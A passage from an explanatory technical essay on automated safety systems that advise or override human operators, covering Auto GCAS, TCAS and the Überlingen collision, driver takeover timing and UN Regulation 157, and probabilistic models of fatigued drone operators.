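The system uses the aircraft's position, its motion and a model of its performance to continually predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now. It compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes how the system intervenes only when the path is about to touch the terrain, rolling the wings level and pulling up at 5 g. The switching condition is the same as in the jet example, but with a three-dimensional recovery and real terrain instead of a flat floor.

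The engineers ranked their goals in the order "do no harm", "do not impede", "avoid collision". The system must not itself endanger the aircraft, for instance by acting on bad data, and it must not interrupt a manoeuvre that the pilot can complete safely. Preventing a crash comes last because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would probably switch off a system that kept interrupting them. The engineers accepted that the system would fail to prevent some crashes in order to keep needless recoveries very rare.

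Pilots can override the recovery or add to it. In one case, a student pilot lost consciousness during a high-speed manoeuvre. According to Fighter Sweep, the recovery began at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and the fall from 17,000 feet to the ground would have taken about 15 seconds. At that rate, the aircraft was roughly eight seconds from impact. The student regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. A system that needed his response would have depended on him waking in time.

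The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives the latest official count, 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The Mobility Forum's *Software Saves Lives* (2022) quotes figures of 15 people and 11 F-16s, possibly because it adds three pilots from other incidents. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes ongoing work to expand and upgrade the system.

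A count of saves doesn't give a miss rate, because it leaves out the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory's statement that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of such crashes is an estimate of capability, not an operational record. Flight tests provide firmer evidence about reliability, with the U.S. Air Force reporting 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure. If those trials were independent and representative, the true failure rate is very likely below about 0.2% (3 divided by 1,670, a standard approximation for the 95% upper limit when no failures occur). Protection still depends on the map, because a monitor that compares the aircraft's path with stored terrain can't detect a mast that isn't in the data.

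Pilots resisted the idea at first. NASA's Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, told Space Daily that their opinion reversed completely within weeks of the system's introduction (*NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*).

### TCAS leaves the manoeuvre to the pilot

Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, which queries the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates how soon each will come close. If one may become a threat, TCAS issues a traffic advisory to point it out to the crew. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, which tells the crew to climb, descend or level off, for example. When both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that they don't tell both crews to climb or both to descend.

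The calculation assumes that the crew begins to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerates vertically at 0.25 g. An aircraft in level flight then takes another 3.1 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute. Twenty seconds after the advisory, it will have moved about 336 feet vertically, or only about 211 feet if the crew takes 10 seconds to react.

EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, compared these assumptions with what crews do. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace and classified 894 climb, descend and level-off advisories by how the aircraft was moving 8 seconds after each one. The table combines their two kinds of level-off advisory.

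| Advisory | Number | Followed | Too weak | No response | Wrong direction | Too strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 148 | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| Descend | 122 | 34% | 35% | 23% | 4% | 4% |
| Level off | 624 | 65% | 28% | 2% | 0% | 4% |
| All | 894 | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |

Slow responses don't fully explain the low figures. Crews were following 54% of the advisories still in force after 12 seconds, and most pilots who at first responded weakly or not at all to a climb or descend advisory continued that way. Crews seem to have the most difficulty following an advisory when they start from level flight. Of the 22 crews who received a climb advisory while flying level, 15 did not respond at all.

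These rates depend heavily on the definition of compliance. FlightGlobal reported that, by the study's original method, crews followed only 38% of first advisories and did the opposite of 33%. That method measured only the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds. A crew that was climbing fast when told to level off, and was still slowing the climb at that point, counted as having done the opposite. The later method, used in the table, gives credit for a change in the right direction and allows 300 feet per minute for radar error. Radar updates only every 4 seconds, so the timing is also uncertain.

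The crew's response to an advisory affects how far apart the aircraft pass. In close encounters with a descend advisory, the average vertical distance at the closest point was 393 feet when the crew followed the advisory (five cases) and 250 feet when they did not respond (nine cases). It was 69 feet in the one case where the crew did the opposite. These are very few cases, but climb advisories show the same pattern.

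Equipment problems were much rarer than poor responses. Over two weeks, TCAS was not operating on 1.4% of airline flights, and on another 0.6% it was in a mode that gives only traffic advisories. The rate of effective response, h in the combined miss rate from the opening section, therefore has far more room for improvement.

The study did not investigate why pilots failed to comply. Some may have had the other aircraft in sight and judged the manoeuvre unnecessary. Pilots may also have lacked practice. The data contain 1,256 first advisories in over nine million flight hours, or about one per 7,200 hours. A pilot who flies 700 hours a year would see one roughly every ten years, and so would get nearly all their practice in simulators.

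### The collision at Überlingen

On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had working TCAS, and both crews received correct advisories in time. The timeline below follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the German accident investigators (BFU).

| Seconds before collision | Boeing 757 | Tupolev Tu-154 |
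|---|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS gives a traffic advisory | TCAS gives a traffic advisory |
| 43 | | The controller instructs the crew to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises "descend" | TCAS advises "climb" |
| 34 | The crew disconnects the autopilot and begins to descend | The crew continues to descend |
| 29 | | The controller repeats the instruction |
| 22 | TCAS advises "increase descent" | |
| 13 | The crew reports a "TCAS descent" to the controller | |
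| 8 | | TCAS advises "increase climb" |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller in Zurich had noticed the conflict late and was trying to correct it. He did not know that TCAS had since advised the Tupolev to climb. He also told the Tupolev's crew that the Boeing was to their right, when it was approaching from the left. The crew received opposite instructions from TCAS and the controller, and they followed the controller.

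BFU treats this choice as an immediate cause of the accident, alongside the controller's late action. It also identifies systemic causes. The air navigation company had for years tolerated a single controller working at night while a colleague rested. The rules on TCAS from the international aviation body ICAO, national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were incomplete and partly contradictory, so it is unfair to say that the Tupolev's pilots simply disobeyed a clear rule.

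Even the Boeing's response fell short of the response assumed in the TCAS model. Its crew reacted within about 2 seconds, faster than the model's 5. But the flight recorder shows a change in vertical acceleration of only about 0.1 g, and the aircraft took about 14 seconds from the advisory to reach 1,500 feet per minute, compared with just over 8 seconds in the model.

The guarantee thus depended on an unstated assumption about the controller. TCAS coordinated the two aircraft correctly but had no means of informing the controller, who learned of its advisories only if a crew found time to tell him. The Boeing's crew reported their advisory 23 seconds after receiving it.

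### What changed afterwards

ICAO changed its rules so that crews must follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The procedures summarised by IATA, the airlines' association, also require crews to tell the controller immediately when an advisory departs from their clearance, and to return to the assigned level once the conflict is over. The rule removes the dilemma that the Tupolev's crew faced, but the EUROCONTROL figures date from well over a decade after it took effect.

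Engineers also changed the software. TCAS version 7.1, which Europe now requires, can detect that an aircraft isn't following its advisory and reverse the instructions when both aircraft are climbing or both are descending. In a case like Überlingen, it could change the compliant crew's advisory from descend to climb. It thus monitors the pilot's response, while the older version relied more often on the assumption that the pilot would comply.

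Aircraft makers have also reduced what the pilot has to do. According to 50 Sky Shades, Airbus gave its A380 and A350 an autopilot that flies the advisory, partly because it feared that pilots might react slowly or incorrectly. If the autopilot is off, a display guides the pilot through the manoeuvre. Airbus also offers a function that reduces the number of advisories in congested airspace.

Many of those advisories arise because TCAS has no information about the crew's intentions. For example, an aircraft may be climbing fast to a level 1,000 feet below another. The crew knows the aircraft will level off, but TCAS extrapolates the current climb and predicts a collision. Engineers call the resulting advisory a nuisance alarm because it is correct under TCAS's rule but unnecessary.

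ACAS X, the successor to TCAS, addresses both nuisance alarms and uncertainty about how pilots will respond. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed it with MIT Lincoln Laboratory. ACAS X looks up its decisions in tables computed in advance, whereas TCAS uses rules that engineers wrote by hand. To build the tables, the designers assign probabilities to how the aircraft might move and how late the pilot might respond. They set a very large penalty for a collision and small penalties for alerts and changes of advice. A computer then works backwards from the closest approach to find the choice with the lowest expected penalty in each situation. ACAS X therefore waits when more information is likely to be worth the delay. The airliner version advises the pilot, while a version for large drones can start the manoeuvre automatically.

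### Why most alarms about a rare hazard are false

In the opening section's example of a rare hazard, only about one alert in 23 was real. Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. If p is the share of encounters that are dangerous, and d and f are the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates, the probability that an alarm is genuine is

P(danger given an alarm) = dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1%, most of a monitor's alarms can be false if dangerous encounters are rare. Suppose that 1 encounter in 10,000 is dangerous and that the monitor detects 99% of the dangerous ones. In a million encounters, the 100 dangerous ones produce 99 true alarms, and the other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, or about 1%, are true.

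Perfect detection would add only one true alarm and barely change the share of alarms that are genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alarms, and half of all alarms would then be genuine. As a rule of thumb, an alarm is more likely to be true than false only if the false-alarm rate is lower than the frequency of the hazard.

TCAS does much better than the 1% in this example. The EUROCONTROL data include more than a million encounters, loosely defined as two aircraft near each other, and only 1,084 of them, about 0.1%, led to an advisory. But if 100 of the million encounters were dangerous, at most about one advisory in eleven would be genuine.

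A pilot who knows that any single alarm is probably false has a reason to look out of the window before acting, even though the designers assumed a prompt response. This hesitation is sensible, but it delays the response when the alarm is real.

The compliance data don't show this effect clearly. Pilots followed level-off advisories about twice as often as climb or descend advisories, although level-off advisories are the typical nuisance alarm. One likely reason is that the crew was about to level off anyway. Pilots also rarely receive advisories, which limits how much distrust they can learn from personal experience, so stories from colleagues may matter more.

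Auto GCAS largely avoids unnecessary activations by acting late. It has to allow almost no time for reaction, so it can wait until nearly every aircraft in the same situation would crash without intervention. An advisory has to come earlier to give the pilot time to respond, and many of the aircraft that trigger it would have been safe without it.

### When overriding beats advising

Overriding is clearly better when a person has too little time to respond, or when the hazard itself disables the person. Auto GCAS handles both cases. Its task is also unusually well defined, because the ground doesn't move, the map shows where it is, and pulling up is almost always safe.

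For other systems, the choice depends on the cost of a mistaken takeover. Let q be the share of activations that are genuine, h again the rate of effective response, L the loss from an accident and c the cost of a needless automatic manoeuvre. Assume that people ignore every false alert at no cost, which favours advising, and that automatic recovery always works, which favours overriding. Advising then costs q(1 − h)L per activation and overriding costs (1 − q)c, so overriding is better when

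c / L < (1 − h) × q / (1 − q).

With q at 1% and h at 55%, overriding is better if a needless manoeuvre is less than about 1/220 as bad as an accident. That probably holds for a brief climb in empty airspace, but a needless manoeuvre on a crowded approach could cause a second conflict. If triggering later raises q to 50%, the limit rises to 0.45, and overriding is better in almost any plausible case. The value of h is only illustrative, since a weak response can still prevent a collision.

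Overriding the pilot is worse than advising when the monitor lacks facts that the pilot has, or acts on false ones. On the Boeing 737 MAX, an automatic function called MCAS pushed the nose down when sensor data indicated an approaching stall. False sensor readings triggered it repeatedly on two flights, one in 2018 and one in 2019. The pilots could not regain control, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people. MCAS could act on data from a single sensor, it activated again after the pilots countered it, and the crews had little or no training on it. An advisory based on the same false readings would have been a nuisance, but the crews could have ignored it.

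Both Auto GCAS and an autopilot that flies TCAS advisories let the pilot intervene. The guarantee therefore assumes that the pilot will not stop a correct manoeuvre, rather than that the pilot will act correctly within 5 seconds. An unconscious pilot cannot interfere and a distracted one probably won't, but a pilot who is awake and misinformed might. At Überlingen, an automatic climb would have saved the aircraft only if the Tupolev's crew had left the autopilot engaged while a controller was telling them to descend.

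## A car controller that must warn the driver in time

TCAS is designed on the fixed assumption that the crew begins to respond within 5 seconds. A designer can instead treat the response time as an input and have an algorithm calculate when each warning must be issued. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) does this for a car that drives itself most of the time. The algorithm produces the controller together with a proof of what the controller guarantees, so the proof's assumptions about the driver are unusually easy to see.

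An automatic controller drives the car, but the driver can override it at any moment, for example by pressing the brake. An advisory monitor follows the traffic and decides when to ask the driver to take over. Li and colleagues rejected the opposite arrangement, in which the controller overrides the driver, because they considered it unsafe when nobody can fully model the surroundings.

### The four criteria

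Time advances in steps, and T is the number of steps the driver needs to respond. Li and colleagues derived four criteria from a 2013 policy statement by the US road-safety agency NHTSA:

- monitoring: the decision to warn depends only on events up to now, including the latest move by other traffic, and not on predictions;
- minimally intervening: the warnings keep a cost as low as possible, which combines the probability that a failure would really follow with the burden of having the driver in control;
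- prescient: each warning comes at least T steps before any unsafe state;
- conditionally correct: the automatic controller stays out of unsafe states until it issues a warning, and for T − 1 steps afterwards.

The second and third criteria conflict, since earlier warnings are more often unnecessary.

### How the algorithm chooses the moment to warn

The designer first writes a specification in temporal logic that requires the car to obey its rules as long as its surroundings behave within stated limits. An existing algorithm then treats driving as a game between the car and its environment and searches for a controller that wins against every permitted behaviour. If it finds one, the car needs no driver. Often there is none, because in the worst case other vehicles could box the car in. The method then continues in five steps.

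1. It computes a counterstrategy, a plan by which the environment can force the car to break a rule. The plan forms a graph in which each arrow stands for one move by the environment and the car's reply. A state counts as a failure if the car has no legal reply left, or if the environment can trap it in a loop where it never reaches a required goal. The algorithm merges each loop into a single state.
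2. It removes every state that is within T − 1 steps of a failure, since a warning there would come too late.
3. It gives each remaining arrow a weight. An arrow that leads straight into a failure has weight 1. Any other arrow out of a state q has the weight p × ℓ(q) / c(q), where ℓ(q) is the smallest number of steps from q to a failure, c(q) is the number of moves open to the environment in q, and p is a penalty that the designer chooses.
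4. It finds the cheapest cut, the set of arrows with the lowest total weight that separates the starting states from the removed ones.
5. It turns each arrow in the cut into an assumption of the form "in this situation, the traffic does not make that move next". It then builds a controller that obeys the specification as long as these assumptions hold, and a monitor that warns the driver as soon as the traffic breaks one.

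Dividing by c(q) rests on the simplifying assumption that the environment is equally likely to make any of its moves, so a dangerous move is less likely when there are many others. The factor ℓ(q) penalizes early handovers more heavily because the driver would spend longer in control.

### A worked example with six states

Suppose a car must keep a minimum gap to the vehicle in front. The table gives an invented counterstrategy. Any move that is not dangerous ends the threat.

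| State | Situation | Moves open to the traffic | Dangerous moves | Steps to failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | normal traffic | 4 | to A, to B | 4 |
| A | a lorry in the next lane drifts towards the line | 4 | to C | 3 |
| B | the car in front slows down | 4 | to C | 3 |
| C | the gap in front is short | 2 | to D | 2 |
| D | the vehicle in front brakes hard | 2 | to F | 1 |
| F | the car cannot keep the minimum gap | – | – | 0 |

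With p = 0.2, the two arrows out of S each have a weight of 0.2 × 4/4 = 0.2. The arrows from A and B to C each have a weight of 0.2 × 3/4 = 0.15. The arrow from C to D has a weight of 0.2 × 2/2 = 0.2, and the arrow into F has a weight of 1.

If the driver needs three steps, the algorithm removes C, D and F. It can then cut both arrows out of S (a total of 0.4), both arrows into C (0.3), or one of each (0.35). It cuts the arrows into C because they have the lowest total. The monitor therefore gives no warning when the lorry drifts, but warns the driver if the lorry then cuts in, while the car is still in state A, three steps from failure.

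The next table shows the same calculation for other values of T. If the traffic's moves are random and nobody intervenes, the car fails in 1 of 32 runs on average.

| T | Removed states | Arrows in the cut | Weight of the cut | Warnings per 32 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F | C→D | 0.2 | 2 |
| 2 | D, F | C→D | 0.2 | 2 |
| 3 | C, D, F | A→C, B→C | 0.3 | 4 |
| 4 | A, B, C, D, F | S→A, S→B | 0.4 | 16 |

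A longer T causes more warnings because the monitor has to act on earlier signs of danger, most of which are not followed by a failure. With T = 2, half of the warnings precede a real failure. With T = 4, only one in sixteen does, and the driver gets a warning in half of the runs. With T = 5, even normal traffic is too close to failure and no cut exists. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that every failure is at least T steps from the start.

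In *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, Sadigh (2017) treats the position of the cut as a measure of caution. A cut near the start prevents trouble early, but one closer to the failure leaves the automatic controller in charge for longer.

### The car-following example

The 2014 paper applies the algorithm to three cars on a two-lane road divided into squares. Car A is automatic and must keep car B in view. Its sensors reach two squares ahead unless another car blocks them. Cars A and C can advance up to two squares per step, and car B only one. At the start, B is directly ahead of A, and C is in the other lane slightly behind A. If C pulls forward and moves between A and B, A loses sight of B.

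With T = 1, the algorithm finds three opening moves that the monitor must watch for:

- B advances one square and C two;
- B stays where it is and C advances one square;
- B stays where it is and C advances two squares.

As long as the other cars make none of these moves, the controller provably keeps B in view without help. If they make one, the monitor warns the driver at least one step before A could lose B.

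Li and colleagues don't state how many seconds a step lasts. They cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so with T = 1 a step would have to last 2.5 seconds to cover the whole range. A car at 100 km/h would then travel 69 m between checks. Half-second steps would be more realistic but would require T = 5 and a much larger graph. The example also involves no human driver, so it tests the algorithm but not the handover.

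### What the theorem assumes about the driver

The theorem states that for any T, the algorithm produces either a fully automatic controller that satisfies the specification or a shared controller that meets all four criteria. Besides the assumption about distance from the start, the theorem assumes that the counterstrategy forces a failure as quickly as possible. Otherwise, the failure could be closer than it appears in the graph.

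Li and colleagues do not restrict the driver's behaviour in their proof. It can be "any arbitrary relation" between what the driver perceives and how the driver acts, which includes a driver who is asleep or one who accelerates into the lorry. The theorem still holds for these drivers because it guarantees only that, at the moment of the warning, the car is in a safe state and the driver has enough time to take over. The guarantee ends T − 1 steps after the warning, and Li and colleagues assume that the driver has taken over by then.

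Even a prompt and skilful driver may fail. In the model, the driver has the same information and possible actions as the automatic controller. The counterstrategy defeats every such controller, so it would also defeat the driver if the other vehicles followed it. There are good reasons to involve a driver in practice, but they all lie outside the model. The driver may see something the sensors can't, or may break a rule the controller had to keep, for example by giving up on following car B. The other vehicles may also turn out not to be hostile.

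Sadigh left models of the operator to future work. The next section describes one approach, which assigns probabilities to what the operator does.

### How long drivers take to respond

The reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds come from 1982 work on drivers' responses to road events, so they describe people who were already driving. Someone whose car has been driving itself must look up and work out what is happening before reacting. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on handovers from the car to the driver. It defines takeover time as the interval from the request to the driver's first conscious input, typically turning the wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal by more than 10%.

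An earlier analysis found average takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall average of 2.72 seconds. Records of 1,143 takeovers from four car manufacturers gave lower averages, between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Response times from simulators may therefore not apply to real cars.

Distraction can slow a driver's takeover, though perhaps less than one might expect. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, tabulated in the review, a phone conversation lengthened the average takeover time by 0.1 to 0.4 seconds in five of six comparisons and shortened it in the sixth. Going from light to medium traffic added 0.6 to 1.0 seconds. But drivers can watch the road while talking on the phone, so the result provides little evidence about drivers who are reading or asleep.

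Drivers also need time to finish responding after their first input. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) tested 57 people in a simulator at 100 km/h. Each request to take over came 7 seconds, or 194 m, before a crashed vehicle that the driver had to steer around. Results were best when drivers had about 5 to 6 seconds left after their first input. Adding this to the average of 2.72 seconds gives a T of roughly 8 seconds.

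A memory task during automated driving brought these drivers closer to a collision but had no significant effect on whether they felt they had enough time. Drivers asked how much warning they need may therefore give too low a figure. The test was also fairly easy in one respect, because the car had driven itself for only 30 to 60 seconds before each request. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders in SAE Level 3* (2026) used 20 minutes of monotonous automated driving, because long periods with little to do make drivers sleepy and less ready to respond. *When Context Dominates* (2026) links the slower and less effective responses to being less aware of the traffic. The section on Uber's test crash covers why people stop watching.

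### Why the average is the wrong value for T

The theorem applies only if T is long enough for the driver actually in the car. If a designer sets T to the average response time, a large share of drivers will respond too late. The distribution also has a long tail of slow responses, as Liang and colleagues emphasise, so the slowest drivers will respond much too late.

We can make a rough calculation from one group in Körber's experiment, young drivers in medium traffic without a phone. Their takeover times averaged 3.32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.44 seconds. We assume the times follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for data with a long right tail.

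| Time allowed | Distance at 100 km/h | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers with no input yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 s (the average) | 92 m | 120 m | 42% |
| 6 s | 167 m | 217 m | 5% |
| 8 s | 222 m | 289 m | 1% |
| 11 s | 306 m | 397 m | 0.1% |

Cutting the share of late drivers from 5% to 0.1% nearly doubles the distance at which the car must recognise the danger. The times in the table run only until the driver's first input. If the danger is 10 seconds away and a driver needs 5.5 seconds for the manoeuvre, the first input must come within 4.5 seconds, and about 17% of this group would be too slow. The longest times in the table depend heavily on the assumed distribution, and no finite T is long enough for a driver who has fallen asleep.

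Choosing a very large T doesn't solve the problem, because it produces many warnings that turn out to be unnecessary, as the six-state example showed. Drivers may also mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them, according to research that Liang and colleagues cite. They also report that drivers generally respond more slowly when they have more time. A designer therefore can't measure T once and enter it into the algorithm, because the timing of the warning changes T.

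### UN Regulation 157 and the minimal-risk manoeuvre

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets the conditions for approving automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane at up to 130 km/h on roads with separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the system reaches its limits, it must issue a transition demand, a request that the driver take over. It keeps driving in the meantime. If the driver doesn't respond, the warning must become more insistent within 4 seconds and include a vibration or another signal that the driver can feel.

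If the driver still does not respond, the car performs what the regulation calls a "minimum risk manoeuvre". It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 m/s². The car must wait at least 10 seconds after the demand before starting the manoeuvre, but it may start immediately if the car or the system has a severe failure.

As far as the published amendment history shows, the ten-second limit still applies in 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) summarises four supplements from 2023 to 2025, none of which changes the limit, and GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a British proposal from May 2026 that mainly concerns wording and incident reports. A broader regulation on automated driving, number 185, is not yet in force because the United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July with a six-month period for objections. In October, four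 countries and a road-safety group proposed adding an explicit rule that the car must fall back to a safe stop if the user isn't suitably engaged when the transition time runs out, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

If a car travelling at 130 km/h demands that the driver take over and nobody responds, it covers 361 m in the ten seconds before it starts braking and another 163 m while braking at 4 m/s². It therefore stops about 520 m and 19 seconds after the demand, assuming it doesn't slow down earlier. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the United Nations regulation requires a demand early enough for the car to stop before it gets there. For an unexpected event, such as a load falling from a lorry, the demand comes when the system detects the problem, and the problem may be much less than ten seconds away. The car must then deal with the danger on its own, by emergency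 braking if necessary.

The ten seconds serve a different purpose from T. In the 2014 method, T is the time between the warning and a danger that only the driver is supposed to handle. Under the regulation, the car remains responsible while it waits and has a backup if the driver never responds, much like the recovery function in a Simplex design. If a safe stop is always possible, the driver is needed only to continue the journey, not to prevent a crash, and a slow response leads at worst to an unnecessary stop.

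A safe stop isn't always possible, however. The brakes or sensors may have failed, and a car that can't change lanes by itself will stop in its own lane, where another vehicle may hit it. The manoeuvre also does little about a driver who responds wrongly. To reduce this risk, the regulation allows a grip on the wheel to end a transition demand only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, for example by checking that they are looking at the road. But firm enough steering overrides the system, and a driver can look at the road without understanding the situation.

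Suppose that 4% of drivers don't respond to a demand to take over, 1% respond dangerously, and 95% of automatic stops are safe. The automatic stop then reduces the share of demands that end badly from 5% to 0.04 × 0.05 + 0.01 = 1.2%. Dangerous responses account for five-sixths of the remaining bad outcomes, and giving drivers more time would help only with the dangerous responses caused by haste.

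## A drone operator who tires: guarantees with probabilities

The algorithm for the self-driving car places no limits on the driver's behavior, so its proof does not cover what happens after the handover. To guarantee more, a designer must describe how the operator behaves. Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues (2015) do this for a surveillance drone in *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators*.

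The drone flies between six waypoints on a road network and films each one. It chooses most of the route itself, while a remote operator steers the camera. If the images of a waypoint are poor, the operator tells the drone to circle and tries again. At three of the waypoints, the operator also chooses the next road. Some roads cross restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect the drone.

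### The operator inside a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process models step-by-step decisions whose results are partly random. It lists the system's possible states, the actions available in each state and, for each action, the probability of every possible next state. A plan specifies which action to take in each situation. Once the plan is fixed, only the results of the actions are uncertain, so a computer can calculate the probability of an event or the average amount of a resource, such as time or fuel, that a mission uses.

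The probabilities may depend only on the current state and action. If the operator's past work affects their accuracy, the state therefore has to include a record of that work. Feng and colleagues use a counter, k, for the number of camera tasks the operator has done since the mission began. Fatigue sets in when k reaches a threshold K. Under low workload, the probability of a good image is

p_low(k) = p_low(0) if k < K, and f × p_low(0) if k ≥ K,

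where f is a number between 0 and 1. The formula for high workload, p_high(k), has the same form but usually a lower starting value. A more proficient operator has higher starting values in both. The model makes workload low or high with equal probability.

In a typical setting, the starting values are 0.9 and 0.8, K is 10 and f is 0.7. The average chance of a good image is then 85% for a fresh operator and 59.5% for a tired one.

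The operator in this model can take a bad image but never mistakes it for a good one, so poor accuracy only causes delay. The model omits the main worry with a human verifier, which is that the person will approve a bad result.

### How the best plan changes with the operator

Feng and colleagues combined the operator model with a model of the drone and gave the result, which had about 60,000 states, to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM searches for the plan that does best on a chosen objective, such as the lowest expected fuel use.

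In one mission, the drone starts at waypoint 1 and has to visit waypoints 2 and 6. A cautious operator always chooses roads that avoid the restricted zones. The best plan for this operator visits waypoint 6 first, returns to the start and then flies to waypoint 2, using 8 units of fuel. Another operator tends to choose roads through the zones. The best plan for this operator visits waypoint 2 first and continues straight to waypoint 6, which uses only 5 units but crosses a zone. PRISM optimized only for fuel, so crossing a zone did not count against a plan.

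PRISM can compute the possible trade-offs between two objectives, here mission time and visits to restricted zones. In the typical setting, the same mission takes about 400 time units if the designers accept an average of 0.75 visits, and at least 1,040 if the drone must avoid the zones altogether.

Fatigue affected these trade-offs less than the operator's starting accuracy or choice of roads did. A rough calculation suggests this is because extra attempts add little time. If attempts are independent, a fresh operator needs on average 1/0.85 = 1.18 attempts per waypoint and a tired one 1/0.595 = 1.68. The tired operator's extra half-circle takes about 5 time units, while flying one road segment takes 60. Fatigue might matter far more in a model where a tired operator could accept a useless image.

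Feng and colleagues had no data from real operators. They chose fictional numbers that fit general trends in human-factors research, so the results demonstrate the method and don't predict how real drone crews would perform.

### Three tasks worked by hand

The following example uses invented numbers, and unlike in the drone study, the operator's errors affect the outcome. A drone must identify three vehicles in turn, and the mission succeeds only if all three identifications are correct. For each vehicle, the drone either relies on its own software or asks the operator. The light is fading, so the software is right with probability 0.85 on the first vehicle, 0.60 on the second and 0.50 on the third.

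A fresh operator is right with probability 0.96 under low workload and 0.84 under high workload, or 0.90 on average. After two tasks, fatigue multiplies the average by 0.7, which gives 0.63.

The calculation starts with the last vehicle and works backwards. Each entry in the table is the probability that the current identification and all later ones are right, if the drone makes the best choices from then on.

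| Vehicle | Operator's earlier tasks (k) | Use the software | Ask the operator | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | 0 or 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | operator |
| Third | 2 | 0.50 | 0.63 | operator |
| Second | 0 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81 | operator |
| Second | 1 | 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 | 0.90 × 0.63 = 0.567 | operator |
| First | 0 | 0.85 × 0.81 = 0.689 | 0.90 × 0.567 = 0.510 | software |

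The best plan uses the software for the first vehicle and the operator for the other two, and it succeeds 69% of the time. Always choosing whichever is more accurate for the current vehicle would use the operator all three times and succeed 51% of the time. The operator is more accurate than the software on the first vehicle too, but using the operator there leaves them tired for the third.

For an operator who never tires (f = 1), asking three times is the best plan, with a success rate of 0.9³ = 73%.

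### From "always" to "with probability at least p"

The monitors and controllers in the earlier sections aim to guarantee that a property always holds. With a fallible operator in the model, the guarantee becomes that the property holds with probability at least p, if the operator model is right. In the three-task example, the property is that all three identifications are correct, and p is 0.68, rounded down.

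Such a guarantee allows individual missions to fail. The value of p also depends on every number in the operator model, not just on a yes-or-no assumption about the person. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* that a provable guarantee applies to the model, not the actual system.

The drone study reports expected times, fuel use and zone visits, but Fu and Topcu (2014) calculate the kind of probability needed here in *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*. In their example, a robot arm puts objects into a box. On its own, it succeeds with 85% of small objects and 50% of large ones. With an operator controlling it remotely, it succeeds with 95% and 75%. The operator can take over only while paying attention, which takes effort. The robot can request attention, but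 a request changes the operator's state only with some probability. Their algorithm finds plans where raising the probability of satisfying the property would require more human effort. Like Feng and colleagues, they take the operator model as given.

*Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), an overview of the field, describes a clear trend towards generating plans with probabilistic guarantees. One of its examples is a system that manages driver attentiveness in partly automated cars.

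### Opportunity, willingness and capability

The drone example assumes that the operator is always at the controls and always willing to help. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan drop both assumptions in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, which concerns software that collects data from wind and solar plants. When the software needs more computing capacity, it can add a server automatically or ask an operator to do it. The operator takes longer but achieves a better result.

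The operator model has three parts: opportunity, willingness and capability. Opportunity means the operator is on site and not busy. Willingness falls as stress rises, and capability depends on training. If the operator has the opportunity, the probability of success is willingness × capability. For example, an operator whose stress is 2 out of 10 has a willingness of 0.8, and with a training level of 0.7 succeeds with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

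A model checker compared the two options across a range of stress and training levels and selected the operator in about 45% of cases. If the operator fails, the software falls back on the automatic method. Cámara and colleagues assumed the formulas for the operator's willingness and capability and left experiments with people to future work.

### Deferring to a person who tires

In the three-task example, a question about an easy vehicle made the operator less reliable on a hard one. The same can happen whenever a monitor escalates decisions to a person. When it does, h in the combined miss rate from the opening section depends on how often the monitor escalates, so it is no longer a constant.

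Machine learning researchers study this as "learning to defer", in which an AI classifier decides some cases and passes others to an expert. Most methods assume the expert's accuracy never changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, which introduces a method called FALCON.

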